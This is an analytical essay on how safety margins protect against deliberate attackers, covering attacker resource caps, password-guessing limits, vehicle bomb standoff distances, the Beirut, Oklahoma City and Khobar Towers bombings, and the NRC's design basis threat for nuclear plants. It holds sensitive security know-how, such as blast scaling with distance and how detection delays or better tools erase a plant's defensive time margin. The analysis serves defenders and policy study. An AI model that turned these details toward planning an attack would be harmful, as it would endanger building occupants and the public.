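# When safety margins protect against deliberate attack: limits on the attacker's resources

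## How a margin can stop an attacker who chooses the load

A safety margin is the amount by which the load a system can withstand exceeds the load its designers expect. Engineers build in margins because loads and materials vary. Wind gusts, crowds gather, and steel is sometimes a little weaker than the drawings assume. A larger margin makes failures from such chance variation rarer.

A safety margin works differently when an attacker chooses the load. Someone who wants to break a beam will use a heavier weight if they can get one, so the margin protects the beam only if something limits the weight they can bring. The same holds for other kinds of load, such as password guesses, altered examples in an AI system's training data, or repeated attempts to talk a chatbot past its safeguards.

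### Random loads and chosen loads

OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, requires most self-supporting portable ladders on construction sites to hold at least four times their maximum intended load. A stepladder intended for 100 kg must therefore hold at least 400 kg. If 400 kg is the largest load it withstands, that is its capacity. Its margin over the intended load is 300 kg, and its factor of safety, which is capacity divided by intended load, is 4. The extra strength covers a heavy toolbox, a worn rung or a worker who jumps off the last step. It isn't meant to stop a saboteur, who could exceed the ladder's capacity by using a forklift to load it with half a tonne of bricks.

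For ordinary use, engineers treat the load as a random quantity L and estimate the probability P(L > C) that it exceeds the capacity C. This probability falls as C grows. *Uncertainty, Design, and Optimization* (2026), a set of course notes from Duke University, uses a "reliability index", the number of standard deviations between the system's average state and failure. *Reliability Analysis Principles*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, gives the formula that converts this index into a failure probability.

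Suppose a load follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and a structure has a capacity of 160. The capacity is 60 units, or four standard deviations, above the mean, so the reliability index is 4 and the chance of failure is about 3 in 100,000. If the designer uses the mean as the design load, the margin is 60 and the factor of safety is 1.6.

An attacker chooses the load rather than drawing it from a probability distribution, so whether an attack can succeed depends on the attacker's cap, the largest load they can apply. A margin stops every attack if it keeps the capacity at or above that cap. For example, a capacity of 160 always stops an attacker capped at 150, but an attacker capped at 170 can exceed it at will.

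| Capacity | Chance of failure under the random load | Attacker capped at 150 | Attacker capped at 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | about 1 in 1,000 | can always succeed | can always succeed |
| 160 | about 3 in 100,000 | never succeeds | can always succeed |
| 175 | about 3 in 10 million | never succeeds | never succeeds |

Suppose the owner strengthens the structure from 160 to 165. The chance of accidental failure drops by more than three quarters, but an attacker who can apply a load of up to 170 can still make the structure fail. Adding another five units of capacity stops that attacker completely. Every increase in capacity makes accidental failure less likely, but it protects against a chosen load only once capacity reaches the attacker's limit.

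The owner rarely knows the cap on the attacker's resources exactly, so it is sensible to add some capacity above the best estimate. Probability matters again here, as the chance that the estimate is wrong, and fifty years of records on ordinary loads contain almost no information about that chance.

A small failure probability also offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. CS 161's *Security Principles*, the textbook of a computer security course at Berkeley, teaches students to assume that if an attack works once in a million tries, the attacker will make a million tries. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is then about 63%. The small probability therefore protects the system only if something limits the attacker to far fewer than a million tries.

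### Planning for the worst case

The difference between chance and choice also affects how a defender should spend money. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that standard probability estimates suit earthquakes and tornadoes but not people who study a target before they strike. An attacker may even read the estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker skips the top two because the defender is probably ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The top two attacks then have a probability of zero because the experts ranked them as most likely.

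Their main example does not need a leaked document. An attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. If there is no defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can guard heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. In a conventional analysis, the attacker is expected to choose B, so the defender spends the whole budget guarding against it. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they switch to A. Splitting the defense then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for guarding against B alone.

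Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reached a more general result of the same kind in *Nature plays with dice*. Their best policy against chance concentrates money on the sites where it has the most effect, while their best policy against an opponent spreads money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

*Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, a 2019 paper, found that defenses can do more good against a deliberate attacker than against random strikes. In data on expected property losses in ten cities, the paper's measure of how much good a defense can do averaged 53% against an attacker who strikes the most valuable undefended city, and less than 9% against random strikes. Losses in the data are very uneven, so defending the few richest targets leaves a deliberate attacker with much less valuable ones, while random strikes land on undefended places anyway. The calculation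 has the attacker pass over the defended cities, so the result assumes that the defenses there are strong enough.

Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, a branch of mathematics that looks for plans that work for every value of the unknown quantities within a stated set. Lecture slides from Stanford show how far the worst case can be from the typical one, using a standard test problem in planning where each coefficient in one constraint can be wrong by up to 0.1%. When the errors are random, the plan breaks the constraint about half the time, and in 18% of trials it misses the required amount by more than 150%. With the worst combination of errors within the same limit, it misses by 450%.

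Designing for every quantity to be at its worst at once requires a large margin. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed a "budget of uncertainty", a limit on how many quantities can go wrong together. Suppose a shelf must hold ten crates labeled 10 kg, each of which may weigh up to 5 kg more than its label. If all ten are as heavy as possible, they weigh 150 kg. With a budget of four, the designer adds only the four largest possible errors to the labeled total of 100 kg, and a shelf that holds 120 kg is safe whichever four crates are overweight.

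Bertsimas and Sim could use probability to justify a small budget, since independent errors rarely all point the same way. That justification fails if an enemy packs the crates. A budget of four then needs a different justification, perhaps that the enemy has only four extra weights or can reach only four crates. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but with an enemy the budget has to be a fact about the attacker rather than a modeling choice.

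### Where a cap comes from

Caps come from physics, cost or access, often in combination.

The firmest limits on an attacker's resources are physical, and they hold however determined the attacker is. The standard example is the vehicle bomb. A truck can carry only so much explosive, so the blast reaching a building at a known distance from the road has an upper limit. The work needed to try every possible encryption key is another such limit.

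Cost is a weaker limit, because it depends on what the attacker wants. The best-known argument for taking it seriously is Herley (2014), *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, which deals with criminals who attack for money. Averaged over all attacks, including failures, their gain must exceed their cost. That cost includes finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into cash, both of which are harder than they sound. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", who accepts the transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and the supply of mules limits these thefts more than the supply of passwords does.

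Finding victims is a statistical problem. If 1 person in 10,000 is worth attacking and a criminal needs 1 attack in 20 to pay off, the criminal needs a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else, and signs that strong are rare. Herley separates "scalable" attacks, such as mass phishing emails, whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims, from attacks that need effort for each victim. Most kinds of attack are of the second type, and the search for targets can use up their profit.

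A cap that depends on the cost of an attack can change. When Herley wrote, tailoring an email to one person took human labor, and he classed such messages as non-scalable. A language model can now write them for very little money. The profit condition still applies, but its inputs have changed.

Of the limits on an attacker, access is the one that defenders most often set themselves. CS 161's textbook gives the example of safes. A TL-15 safe, at about $3,000, resists common tools for 15 minutes, while a TXTL-60, at $50,000 or more, resists tools, a cutting torch and up to four ounces of explosive for an hour. The safe's capacity is the number of minutes it can resist, and the cap on the attack is the time a burglar has before somebody comes. The safe does not provide that cap, so in an abandoned building the $50,000 model only takes longer to open.

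### Three conditions

The standard way to state such limits in computer security is a threat model. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities an attacker is assumed to have, including information, computing power and control over the system. A threat model also explicitly excludes some threats, because nearly every system falls to an attacker with enough dedication and resources. The guide's model for the internet assumes that the attacker can read, alter and forge almost anything that travels over the network, but has not broken into the computers at either end.

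A margin that relies on a cap on the attacker's resources works only if three conditions hold. The attacker's money, time, equipment, skill and access must be limited. The defender must know how much load the attacker can produce with each unit of these resources. And the limit must cover every route into the system and any number of attackers acting together.

A password example shows what it takes to check them. In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one character says an attacker will fail because the password is too hard to guess. The other replies that "too hard" only expresses the designer's hope, and asks for plain facts. They arrive at two. The first is that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it at least as hard to guess as a random pick from 2^50, or about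 1,100 trillion, possibilities. The second is that no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses.

The second fact needs facts of its own. The system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the total comes to roughly 780 billion guesses, under the trillion. The chance that one of them is right is about 1 in 1,400. (Some chance remains because the password is random. The attacker's effort is not.)

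The load per unit of resource is well established because the defender's software limits each connection to one guess per second. The budget is less certain because it relies on guesses about the attacker's patience ("less than a month") and how many machines they control ("fewer than 300,000"). If several groups pool their machines, the second figure has to cover the combined total. Where loads add up, two attackers who can each apply a load of 100 can together break a structure with a capacity of 160, which neither could break alone.

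The worst problem is that an attacker may be able to bypass the login page. Rescorla and Korver describe "offline" attacks, in which someone captures data derived from the password and tests guesses against it on their own computers. The one-second rule doesn't limit these guesses. At, say, a billion guesses a second, the attacker gets through all 2^50 possibilities in 13 days. The margin calculated for the login page gives no protection against this attack, even though the password is as strong as before. CS 161's textbook illustrates the problem with an expensive deadbolt on a screen door, which a burglar can get past by ripping out the screen.

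### Should a defender assume an unlimited attacker?

People in security disagree about how far to trust such limits. One tradition starts from Bruce Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, which contrasts engineers, who think about how to make things work, with security specialists, who think about how to make them fail. His example is a toy ant farm that comes with a card to send off for live ants. Most buyers see the card as a way to get ants, but Schneier noticed that the company would mail a tube of ants to any address written on it.

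Several readers objected in comments on the essay that good engineers think about failure all the time. They do, but another reader seems right that engineers mostly study accidental failures, such as a flood softening the soil under a building, while security specialists study deliberate ones.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. If 10^100 of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs make the program misbehave, trying a billion random inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe. The margin is enormous against random inputs, but an opponent who understands the program may find a bad one in an afternoon.

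Yudkowsky is equally critical of adding more layers of the same protection. A programmer who worries about a stolen password file might encrypt it and hide the key, then hide a key to that key, and so on up to seven. But an attacker who can read the first two hidden keys can probably read the whole disk, so the seven thefts are not independent. Yudkowsky prefers to store only a one-way hash, a scrambled form that the computer can check a password against but cannot turn back into the password. The designer then no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file.

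Herley objects to the assumption that a defender must block every possible attack. If that were true, blocking all but one attack would be no better than blocking none, so almost every security measure would be useless by itself and defenders would have no basis for deciding what to do first. The assumption also fits the evidence badly, since most people ignore most security advice and are not regularly harmed. With two billion people online, even two million criminals would mean a thousand users for each attacker, so almost no user could have a persistent attacker of their own. Herley advises defending against the scalable attacks that reach everyone, and giving low priority to attacks where good targets are scarce, hard to recognize or hard to turn into money.

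Part of this dispute arises because Herley and Yudkowsky consider different targets. Herley is concerned with ordinary users and attackers who want a profit, and he leaves open which targets face the most danger from people with other motives. His averages are little help to the owner of a nuclear plant, who has to worry about one attacker with no interest in profit. Yudkowsky does not assume an unlimited attacker. His password example depends on limits to rate, time and connections, and he wants the designer to state those limits and ask whether they are believable.

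Yudkowsky and Herley still disagree about what to do when the designer cannot verify a limit on the attacker. Yudkowsky would redesign the system so that it no longer needs the limit, while Herley would find out which attacks are demonstrably profitable and spend the money on stopping those. Where one successful attack would be a disaster, Yudkowsky's approach is better if a suitable redesign exists. Often none does, and the defender then has to know which limits a clever opponent can get around. A clever opponent can find new routes of attack and get more load out of the same resources, but can do much less to fit more explosive into a full truck.

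## Vehicle bombs and the size of the vehicle

A vehicle bomb can be no larger than its vehicle can carry. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) puts numbers on this limit for people who must decide how far to evacuate after a bomb threat. The August 2025 edition of CISA's *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Card* (2025) gives these figures for vehicles (1,000 lb is about 450 kg, and 1,000 ft is about 300 m):

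| Vehicle | Explosives capacity | Mandatory evacuation distance | Preferred evacuation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 500 lb | 320 ft | 1,900 ft |
| SUV or van | 1,000 lb | 400 ft | 2,400 ft |
| Small delivery truck | 4,000 lb | 640 ft | 3,800 ft |
| Container or water truck | 10,000 lb | 860 ft | 5,100 ft |
| Semi-trailer | 60,000 lb | 1,570 ft | 9,300 ft |

Everyone inside the mandatory distance has to leave. People between the two distances should move out to the preferred distance or, if they can't, shelter indoors away from windows and outside walls.

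"Capacity" on the card refers to the attacker's vehicle, not the building. *Bomb Threat Stand-Off Distances*, a US government chart with the same weights, defines it as the maximum volume or weight of explosive that could reasonably fit in the vehicle, measured by the amount of TNT that would produce an equal explosion.

The word "reasonably" leaves room for judgment. *Engineering Security*, the New York City Police Department's guide for building owners, puts a compact sedan in the range from 100 to 999 lb, but a standard sedan in the range from 1,000 to 9,999 lb, together with cargo and delivery vans. CISA gives 500 lb for any car, so the two official sources differ by at least a factor of two for a standard sedan. Vehicle size still limits the load, because a sedan cannot hold as much as a semi-trailer.

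### Charge and distance

The load on a building is the blast pressure that reaches it, which depends on the size of the charge and its distance from the building, called the standoff. The distance at which a charge produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the charge's weight. Doubling a charge's width, height and depth makes it eight times as heavy and doubles that distance. In the New York City Police Department's example, an 800 lb charge 10 ft from a building produces about the same peak pressure as a 100 lb charge at 5 ft.

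CISA's distances for vehicles follow this rule closely. A small delivery truck holds 4 times as much explosive as a van, and the mandatory distance rises from 400 to 640 ft, a factor of 1.6, which is about the cube root of 4. A semi-trailer holds 60 times as much as a van, and its distance is about 3.9 times as long. For every vehicle on the card, the mandatory distance in feet is roughly 40 times the cube root of the charge in pounds.

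The rule makes mistakes about the charge less costly for a defender who has plenty of land. If the true charge is twice the estimate, the defender needs only 26% more distance. The same goes for two identical vans parked side by side, so a second attacker adds less than one might expect. (The rule is slightly generous to the defender, because the pressure from a larger charge also lasts longer.)

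Such distances are hard to maintain because they take so much land. A circle with a radius of 400 ft covers about 12 acres, and one with a radius of 1,570 ft covers about 178 acres, which hardly any city building could keep clear. Giving up distance also helps the attacker, because under the cube-root rule, halving the distance cuts the explosive needed to an eighth. A car with 500 lb at 50 ft therefore matches a delivery truck with 4,000 lb at 100 ft.

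### Barriers and searches

A vehicle's size limits the explosive charge it can carry, but on an open road that vehicle could be a semi-trailer carrying 60,000 lb. An owner who cannot plan for a charge that large has to keep larger vehicles out by controlling access.

Barriers limit the size of the bomb an attacker can bring close to a building. The New York City Police Department defines a building's "true perimeter" as its line of anti-ram barriers, or its outer wall if it has no barriers. For buildings it classes as High Tier, it recommends that the main structural elements withstand a charge of thousands of pounds at that perimeter. For a charge touching a column, it recommends planning for only tens of pounds, because an attacker behind the barriers can bring only what a person can carry. The barriers thus reduce the charge to plan for at the column by a factor of about a hundred.

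In 1993, bombers drove a rented van into the World Trade Center's underground garage and set off the equivalent of 900 lb of TNT, killing six people. The bomb was within CISA's figure of 1,000 lb for a van, but the garage let the bombers place it underneath the building. Five reviews between 1984 and 1986 had identified the public garage as a risk.

Searches instead limit how much explosive a vehicle can bring in unnoticed. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-01* (2003), a standard for US military buildings, used two charge weights. Guards would probably find the larger one in a search, so it determined the distance between buildings and the controlled perimeter, where vehicles had not yet been searched. The smaller one determined the distance to roads and parking inside the perimeter, because the standard assumed that this much could get past the guards. The smaller weight was a compromise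 between the chance of detection and the harm the charge would do. For boats, the standard assumed the larger charge, because the water beyond the shoreline was not expected to be controlled.

A limit on the size of a bomb is less reliable when it depends on searches than when it depends on the size of a truck, because guards can miss a bomb. But an attacker can rarely keep trying, as they could when guessing a password, because anyone caught at a gate with a truckload of explosives loses the truck and most likely their freedom.

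The 2003 standard also assumed a parked vehicle, so its distances gave little protection if a truck could drive through the perimeter. The Department of Defense acknowledged that terrorists had already attacked US personnel with bombs larger than either of the standard's charges. But the threats it assumed were more severe than a large majority of past attacks, and protecting every building against the worst case would have cost too much. In an older military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, the "high-level" threat from a parked vehicle was 1,000 lb, no more than CISA's figure for a van.

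Comparison with past attacks is a sensible way to set priorities on a limited budget, but an attacker who knows the planned charge can bring a larger one. That is one reason these figures are often secret. The police department publishes only ranges, partly to keep the exact values from terrorists. The WBDG, an American guide to building design, tells designers that they can get the weights from the relevant federal agency if they need to know them. This secrecy is a sign that the planned charges are not true caps on what an attacker could bring, because an attacker would gain nothing from learning the number if the building could withstand the largest possible charge.

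The US military has since stopped basing its general minimum on an assumed size of explosive charge. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (2018), as amended in May 2024, the minimum measures protect a building against explosions aimed at neighboring buildings. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Revisions to Antiterrorism Criteria for Buildings* (2019) states that the required distances between buildings and parking or roads had been removed, leaving a strip 20 or 50 ft wide along the edge of a base, and that projects would save significant money.

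Where planners identify a specific threat to a building, the 2018 standard still offers guidance based on the cube root of the charge. The closest distance in feet that it allows for a new building is 3 times the cube root of the charge in pounds, or about 48 ft for 4,000 lb. A building that close generally needs a lot of strengthening. An ordinary military building that meets only the minimum therefore has no calculated margin against a truck bomb meant for it. If a building needs such a margin, someone has to choose the charge used to calculate it, as the US nuclear regulator does in its vehicle bomb rule.

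### Beirut, Oklahoma City and Khobar Towers

Three attacks on buildings used by the US government show how well such limits worked. The last column applies the rule behind CISA's mandatory distances to each attack's estimated charge.

| Attack | Charge planners had assumed | Estimated charge (TNT equivalent) | Distance from building | Distance under CISA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beirut, 1983 | none reported | over 12,000 lb | none (inside the lobby) | over 900 ft |
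| Oklahoma City, 1995 | none | about 4,000 lb | about 16 ft from a column | 640 ft |
| Khobar Towers, 1996 | 200 lb | 3,000 to over 30,000 lb, most likely about 5,000 lb | 80 ft | about 680 ft for 5,000 lb |

In Beirut, nobody had enforced a limit on access. On October 23, 1983, a truck bomb destroyed the headquarters of a US Marine battalion at the city's airport and killed 241 American military personnel. *The Terrorist Attack*, a chapter of the official inquiry, reports that the large truck ran over a barbed-wire barrier at more than 35 mph, passed between two guard posts, went through an open gate and exploded in the lobby.

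Barbed wire stops people on foot. The guards' instructions covered parked vehicle bombs but not vehicles that broke through the perimeter, and the sentries on the nearest posts had orders not to load their weapons. The DOD Commission's inquiry (1983) found that the force had received more than 100 warnings of car bombs between May and November, though few were specific. It reported no charge weight that the commanders had planned for.

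The Commission believed that the bomb would probably have caused major damage and significant casualties even if it had exploded on the road, about 330 ft away, so a better barrier would not have been enough. This is consistent with CISA's rule, which calls for nearly three times that distance.

The size of the bomb also counts against the idea of a fixed limit for each type of vehicle. The estimate of over 12,000 lb is higher than CISA's figure for a container or water truck. The FBI said that the bombers had used a technique that greatly magnified the explosive force, and that its forensic experts had never seen a larger conventional blast. A truck limits the weight and volume of its cargo, but the blast also depends on how much force the attacker gets from each pound, which a defender who knows the truck's size still has to estimate. The bomb's estimated size is still far below the 60,000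 lb that CISA gives for a semi-trailer, so a defender who had planned for the largest vehicle on the road would have allowed for a bomb this large.

Oklahoma City is the simplest of the three cases. On April 19, 1995, Timothy McVeigh set off a bomb in a rented truck outside the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building, killing 168 people. *The Oklahoma City Bombing* (1998), an engineering paper, estimates from the crater that the explosion was equal to 4,000 lb of TNT. FEMA's *Mitigation Assessment Team Report* gives about the same figure. Fire Engineering's *Explosion and Collapse* gives 4,800 lb, but that is the weight of the device, not its TNT equivalent.

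The estimate equals CISA's figure for a small delivery truck. This is weak evidence for the card's accuracy, since the 2025 edition came out thirty years after the attack and could have been written with Oklahoma City in mind. Still, the bomb did not exceed the limit set by the vehicle. No one had set a limit on how close the truck could stop to the building. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the bomb exploded about 16 ft from one of the building's columns, and the designers had followed codes that did not require blast resistance.

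Under the cube-root rule, parking the truck 48 ft from that column instead of 16 ft would have reduced the peak pressure on it as much as cutting the charge from 4,000 lb to about 150 lb.

Planners at Khobar Towers, a housing complex for US and allied forces in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had planned for a much smaller vehicle bomb than the one used there on June 25, 1996. Two men parked a tanker truck by the northern fence, 80 ft from an eight-story apartment block, and drove off in a car. The explosion killed 19 Americans and wounded about 500 people.

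The Downing Task Force's *Downing Report*, commissioned by the Secretary of Defense, traces the assumed charge to a paper by an explosives officer at the base. He had calculated the effects of a 200 lb car bomb, about the size of one that had exploded in Riyadh in November 1995. The head of the base's security police told investigators that he considered 200 lb large and had not expected a bomb of thousands of pounds. The Beirut and Oklahoma City bombings had already happened, but the planners based their limit on the latest local attack instead of on what a truck could carry.

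They also did not keep the distance their own assumption required. The explosives officer recommended a perimeter of 300 ft for a 200 lb bomb, but the task force found no evidence that the commander acted on this. The Department of Defense had no binding standard for standoff, and its handbook gave no distance for existing buildings. Most of the people the task force interviewed believed the requirement was at least 100 ft.

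US officers did suggest moving the fence by 10 to 15 ft, but they wanted a better view of the area outside. According to the Congressional Record (1996), their request was still pending in June 1996, seven months after they first made it, though Saudi officials told the task force that no American had asked them. Moving the fence would have made little difference, because with another 15 ft of distance, a 5,000 lb bomb would have produced the same peak pressure as one of about 3,000 lb at the original distance, still fifteen times the charge planners had assumed.

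The barriers at Khobar Towers worked as intended. After the Riyadh bombing, the base strengthened its fence, added a second checkpoint and more concrete barriers, lengthened the winding approach to the gate, and brought in more dogs to search for explosives. The bombers never tried to get in. An Air Force investigator at the base had foreseen this in April, when he wrote that such good security would lead a terrorist to "attempt an attack from a position outside the perimeter" and raised the possibility of a truck parked close to the fence. Brown and Cox warn about this kind of switch. The Saudi police were responsible for the parking lot outside the fence, so the base did not control the limit that mattered most.

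The task force estimated that the bomb was between 3,000 and 8,000 lb, most likely about 5,000 lb. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Defense Special Weapons Agency, which analyzes nuclear blasts, estimated 20,000 to 30,000 lb. CISA's figure for a container or water truck, the closest match on the card to a tanker, is 10,000 lb. The agency's estimate is two to three times that figure, so the bomb was within the limit for that type of vehicle only if the task force was right.

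Defense Secretary William Perry said the bomb was beyond the known abilities of terrorists in Saudi Arabia and had overwhelmed reasonable precautions. On that account the planners were unlucky more than careless, but what terrorists have done before in one country is a poor guide to what a truck can hold. The dispute over the bomb's size also matters less than it seems, because the actual distance of 80 ft was too short for any of the estimates. Extending the explosives officer's 300 ft by the cube-root rule gives about 740 ft for a bomb of 3,000 lb and about 1,600 ft for one of 30,000 lb. The Downing Task Force calculated that at 80 ft even the 200 lb bomb the planners had expected would have killed between five and eleven people.

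## Nuclear plants and the threat fixed by regulation

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US nuclear power plants, decides how strong an attack their owners must prepare for. Its "design basis threat" describes the attackers that a plant must be able to stop. The description covers their number, training, weapons and tactics, the size of any vehicle bomb, and any help from an employee. The aim is to prevent radiological sabotage, meaning an attack that endangers the public by releasing radiation.

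The exact figures are secret. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, gives the public version at the time: several well-trained and dedicated attackers with hand-carried weapons and equipment, helped by someone who knows the plant.

The design basis threat is a declared limit, not a physical one like the size of a truck. It defines the attack a plant's owner must be able to withstand, but it does not prevent a larger group from attacking, and GAO notes that it does not represent the largest attack possible. A plant that can just withstand the declared threat is safe only if no one can mount a stronger attack, or if someone other than the plant's guards would stop one.

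### Margin measured in minutes

Fences and locked doors rarely stop a team with good tools, but they slow it down. GAO names three parts of an effective defense for a fixed site: early detection, enough delay for the guards to take up their positions, and guards who can stop the attackers. The margin is the time intruders still need after detection, minus the time the guards need to get into position.

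Take an invented plant where intruders want to disable a pump. An alarm sounds when they reach the fence. They then need 1 minute to get through the fence, 1 to cross the yard, 3 to break through an outer door, 2 to break through an inner door and 1 to disable the pump, which makes 8 minutes. The guards need 1 minute to confirm the alarm on camera and 4 to reach their positions, which makes 5. The margin is 3 minutes. Small changes can wipe it out:

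| Case | Time intruders need after the alarm | Time defenders need | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the fence | 8 min | 5 min | 3 min |
| No alarm until they are through the outer door | 3 min | 5 min | −2 min |
| Alarm at the fence, but better tools open each door in 30 seconds | 4 min | 5 min | −1 min |
| Alarm at the fence, but the defenders are police 20 minutes away | 8 min | 21 min | −13 min |

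If the alarm sounds late, the outer door adds nothing to the margin, because the intruders get through it before anyone is looking for them. Detecting them earlier gains time, just as a stronger door does. One of the four plants GAO visited to see the changes made after 2001 had added a second detection system far outside its inner fence, though the NRC did not require one.

The case with better tools shows why the equipment in the design basis threat matters. How long a door delays attackers depends on the tools they use. If regulators leave a tool off the list, attackers who bring it could eliminate a safety margin that looked comfortable in the plant's calculations.

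A nuclear plant can control and measure how long intruders have before guards arrive, but it cannot control how many attackers come or what they carry. Guards who arrive in time can still lose if there are too few of them.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants with "force-on-force" exercises, in which a professional team stages an attack with laser weapons. The team tries to reach a target set, the smallest group of equipment whose loss would release radiation. When GAO wrote, an inspection typically included three mock attacks over three days, and the NRC had begun to inspect each site every three years instead of every eight.

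The mock attackers may use only the number of people, weapons, explosives and tactics in the design basis threat. If the guards win, the plant can probably withstand that threat, but the result gives little information about how it would fare against a stronger attack. The NRC had recently approved tougher exercises, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly won their first two.

Plants have often failed even against the declared threat. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 could not stop mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, although the owners had strengthened security in preparation. Edwin Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed the NRC for stricter rules, puts the recent failure rate at 5 to 10% a year. *Nuclear Power Plant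 Security and Vulnerabilities*, a Congressional Research Service report, gives roughly consistent figures for 2012, when attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set in one exercise during 23 inspections.

The exercises can also make a plant's security look better than it is. GAO observed three inspections, and in one the guards may have known about the attack in advance because of a lapse in secrecy. In another, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, though it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them.

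### How the declared threat grew

The NRC has had a design basis threat in its regulations since 1979. At first it described a small team that carried its own equipment and had no vehicle bomb. The NRC considered requiring vehicle barriers in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, when truck bombs were common in the Middle East, but in 1988 it asked only for contingency plans. In 1991 it rejected a petition to add vehicle bombs to the threat, partly because only one truck bombing had occurred in the United States, in 1970, and nobody had used a truck bomb against a nuclear site.

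Two events in 1993 led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider the threat that plants must guard against. An intruder drove a vehicle into the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and bombers attacked the World Trade Center. The NRC's *Protection Against Malevolent Use of Vehicles at Nuclear Power Plants* (1994) added a vehicle bomb to that threat and required barriers to keep vehicles away from vital equipment.

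Several companies and an advisory committee objected that the NRC had not estimated how likely such an attack was. The NRC replied that nobody could meaningfully estimate this, and that arbitrary numbers would be misleading. Instead, it assumed that someone had placed a bomb of the planned size at the most damaging points inside one plant, and found that the added risk of damage to the reactor core could be high.

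The NRC set the size of the bomb after examining several hundred vehicle bombings worldwide over about a decade. Those bombings are far better evidence than the single recent bombing behind the plans at Khobar Towers, but they don't show the most that attackers could do. The NRC pointed out in 1994 that the vehicle, the explosives and the know-how were readily available in the United States. Much the same must have been true in 1991, when it turned down the petition, so the World Trade Center bombing changed the record of past attacks much more than it changed what an attacker could build.

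After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC again enlarged the threat that plants had to defend against. Its orders of April 2003 specified more attackers, a larger vehicle bomb and a longer list of weapons. Plants added guards and bullet-resistant posts and built a second ring of vehicle barriers farther out, some from boulders weighing up to 7 tons. The industry said it had spent more than $1.2 billion on security between the attacks and June 2004.

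Congress then told the NRC to revise the regulation itself and to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and threats from the air. Under the resulting 2007 rule, plants must defend against attackers who are willing to die and may split into teams that enter at several points. The rule also added cyberattacks, bombs carried by boat, and vehicle bombs timed to support an armed assault. In 1994 the NRC had treated a vehicle bomb and a vehicle carrying intruders as separate threats. In January 2009, a staff proposal to expand the attackers' assumed capabilities failed on a 2–2 vote of the commissioners, according to news reports cited by CRS.

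### What private guards can reasonably resist

GAO examined how the NRC set the 2003 threat and found the process generally logical. NRC staff specialists reviewed intelligence on terrorist groups to see who had used each weapon or tactic, how often, and against what kind of target. They chose a number of attackers within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because a bigger group was more likely to be caught before attacking, and they did not expect several teams like those of September 11 to converge on one plant.

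The risk of discovery limits how many attackers can take part, since each extra member of a conspiracy might talk or attract attention. But this limit is much less exact than the limit set by the size of a truck. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that the size of a possible attack was uncertain, and a number that covers most known cells may not cover the largest.

Other parts of the threat changed after the staff showed a draft to the industry in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, argued that a vehicle bomb as large as the draft's was unlikely, that the police would probably notice it, and that some plants lacked the land to keep it at a safe distance. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed. The institute also objected that one weapon would make the plants' existing bulletproof shielding obsolete, and that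 defending against another would initially cost $1 million to $7 million per site. The staff dropped several of the weapons the institute had objected to.

The commissioners removed two more weapons, including one that the staff considered a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s, and reduced the weight of equipment that each attacker could carry. Both changes can make unchanged barriers look better in the time calculation.

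NRC officials told GAO that the staff based its changes on further analysis of intelligence and of which defenses were reasonable, not on the industry's objections. GAO found that the process created the appearance of industry influence, because the same staff assessed the threat and collected the industry's comments, but it did not find that the industry had dictated the result. It also found the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably resist. Officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

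The institute's point about the police concerns attackers, because a bomb that is likely to be noticed is harder to use. A shortage of land is a fact about the plant, and it would help an attacker. One commissioner had a better answer to the shortage, which was to keep the larger bomb in the declared threat and exempt the plants that lacked space. The declared threat would then have stayed closer to the real one, and the NRC would have had a list of the plants that fell short.

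The Department of Energy sets its own design basis threat for government sites that face a similar risk of sabotage. It used intelligence similar to the NRC's but included weapons that the NRC left out. Attackers who choose a commercial plant are presumably no weaker, so the difference probably comes from what each agency was willing to ask of the defenders.

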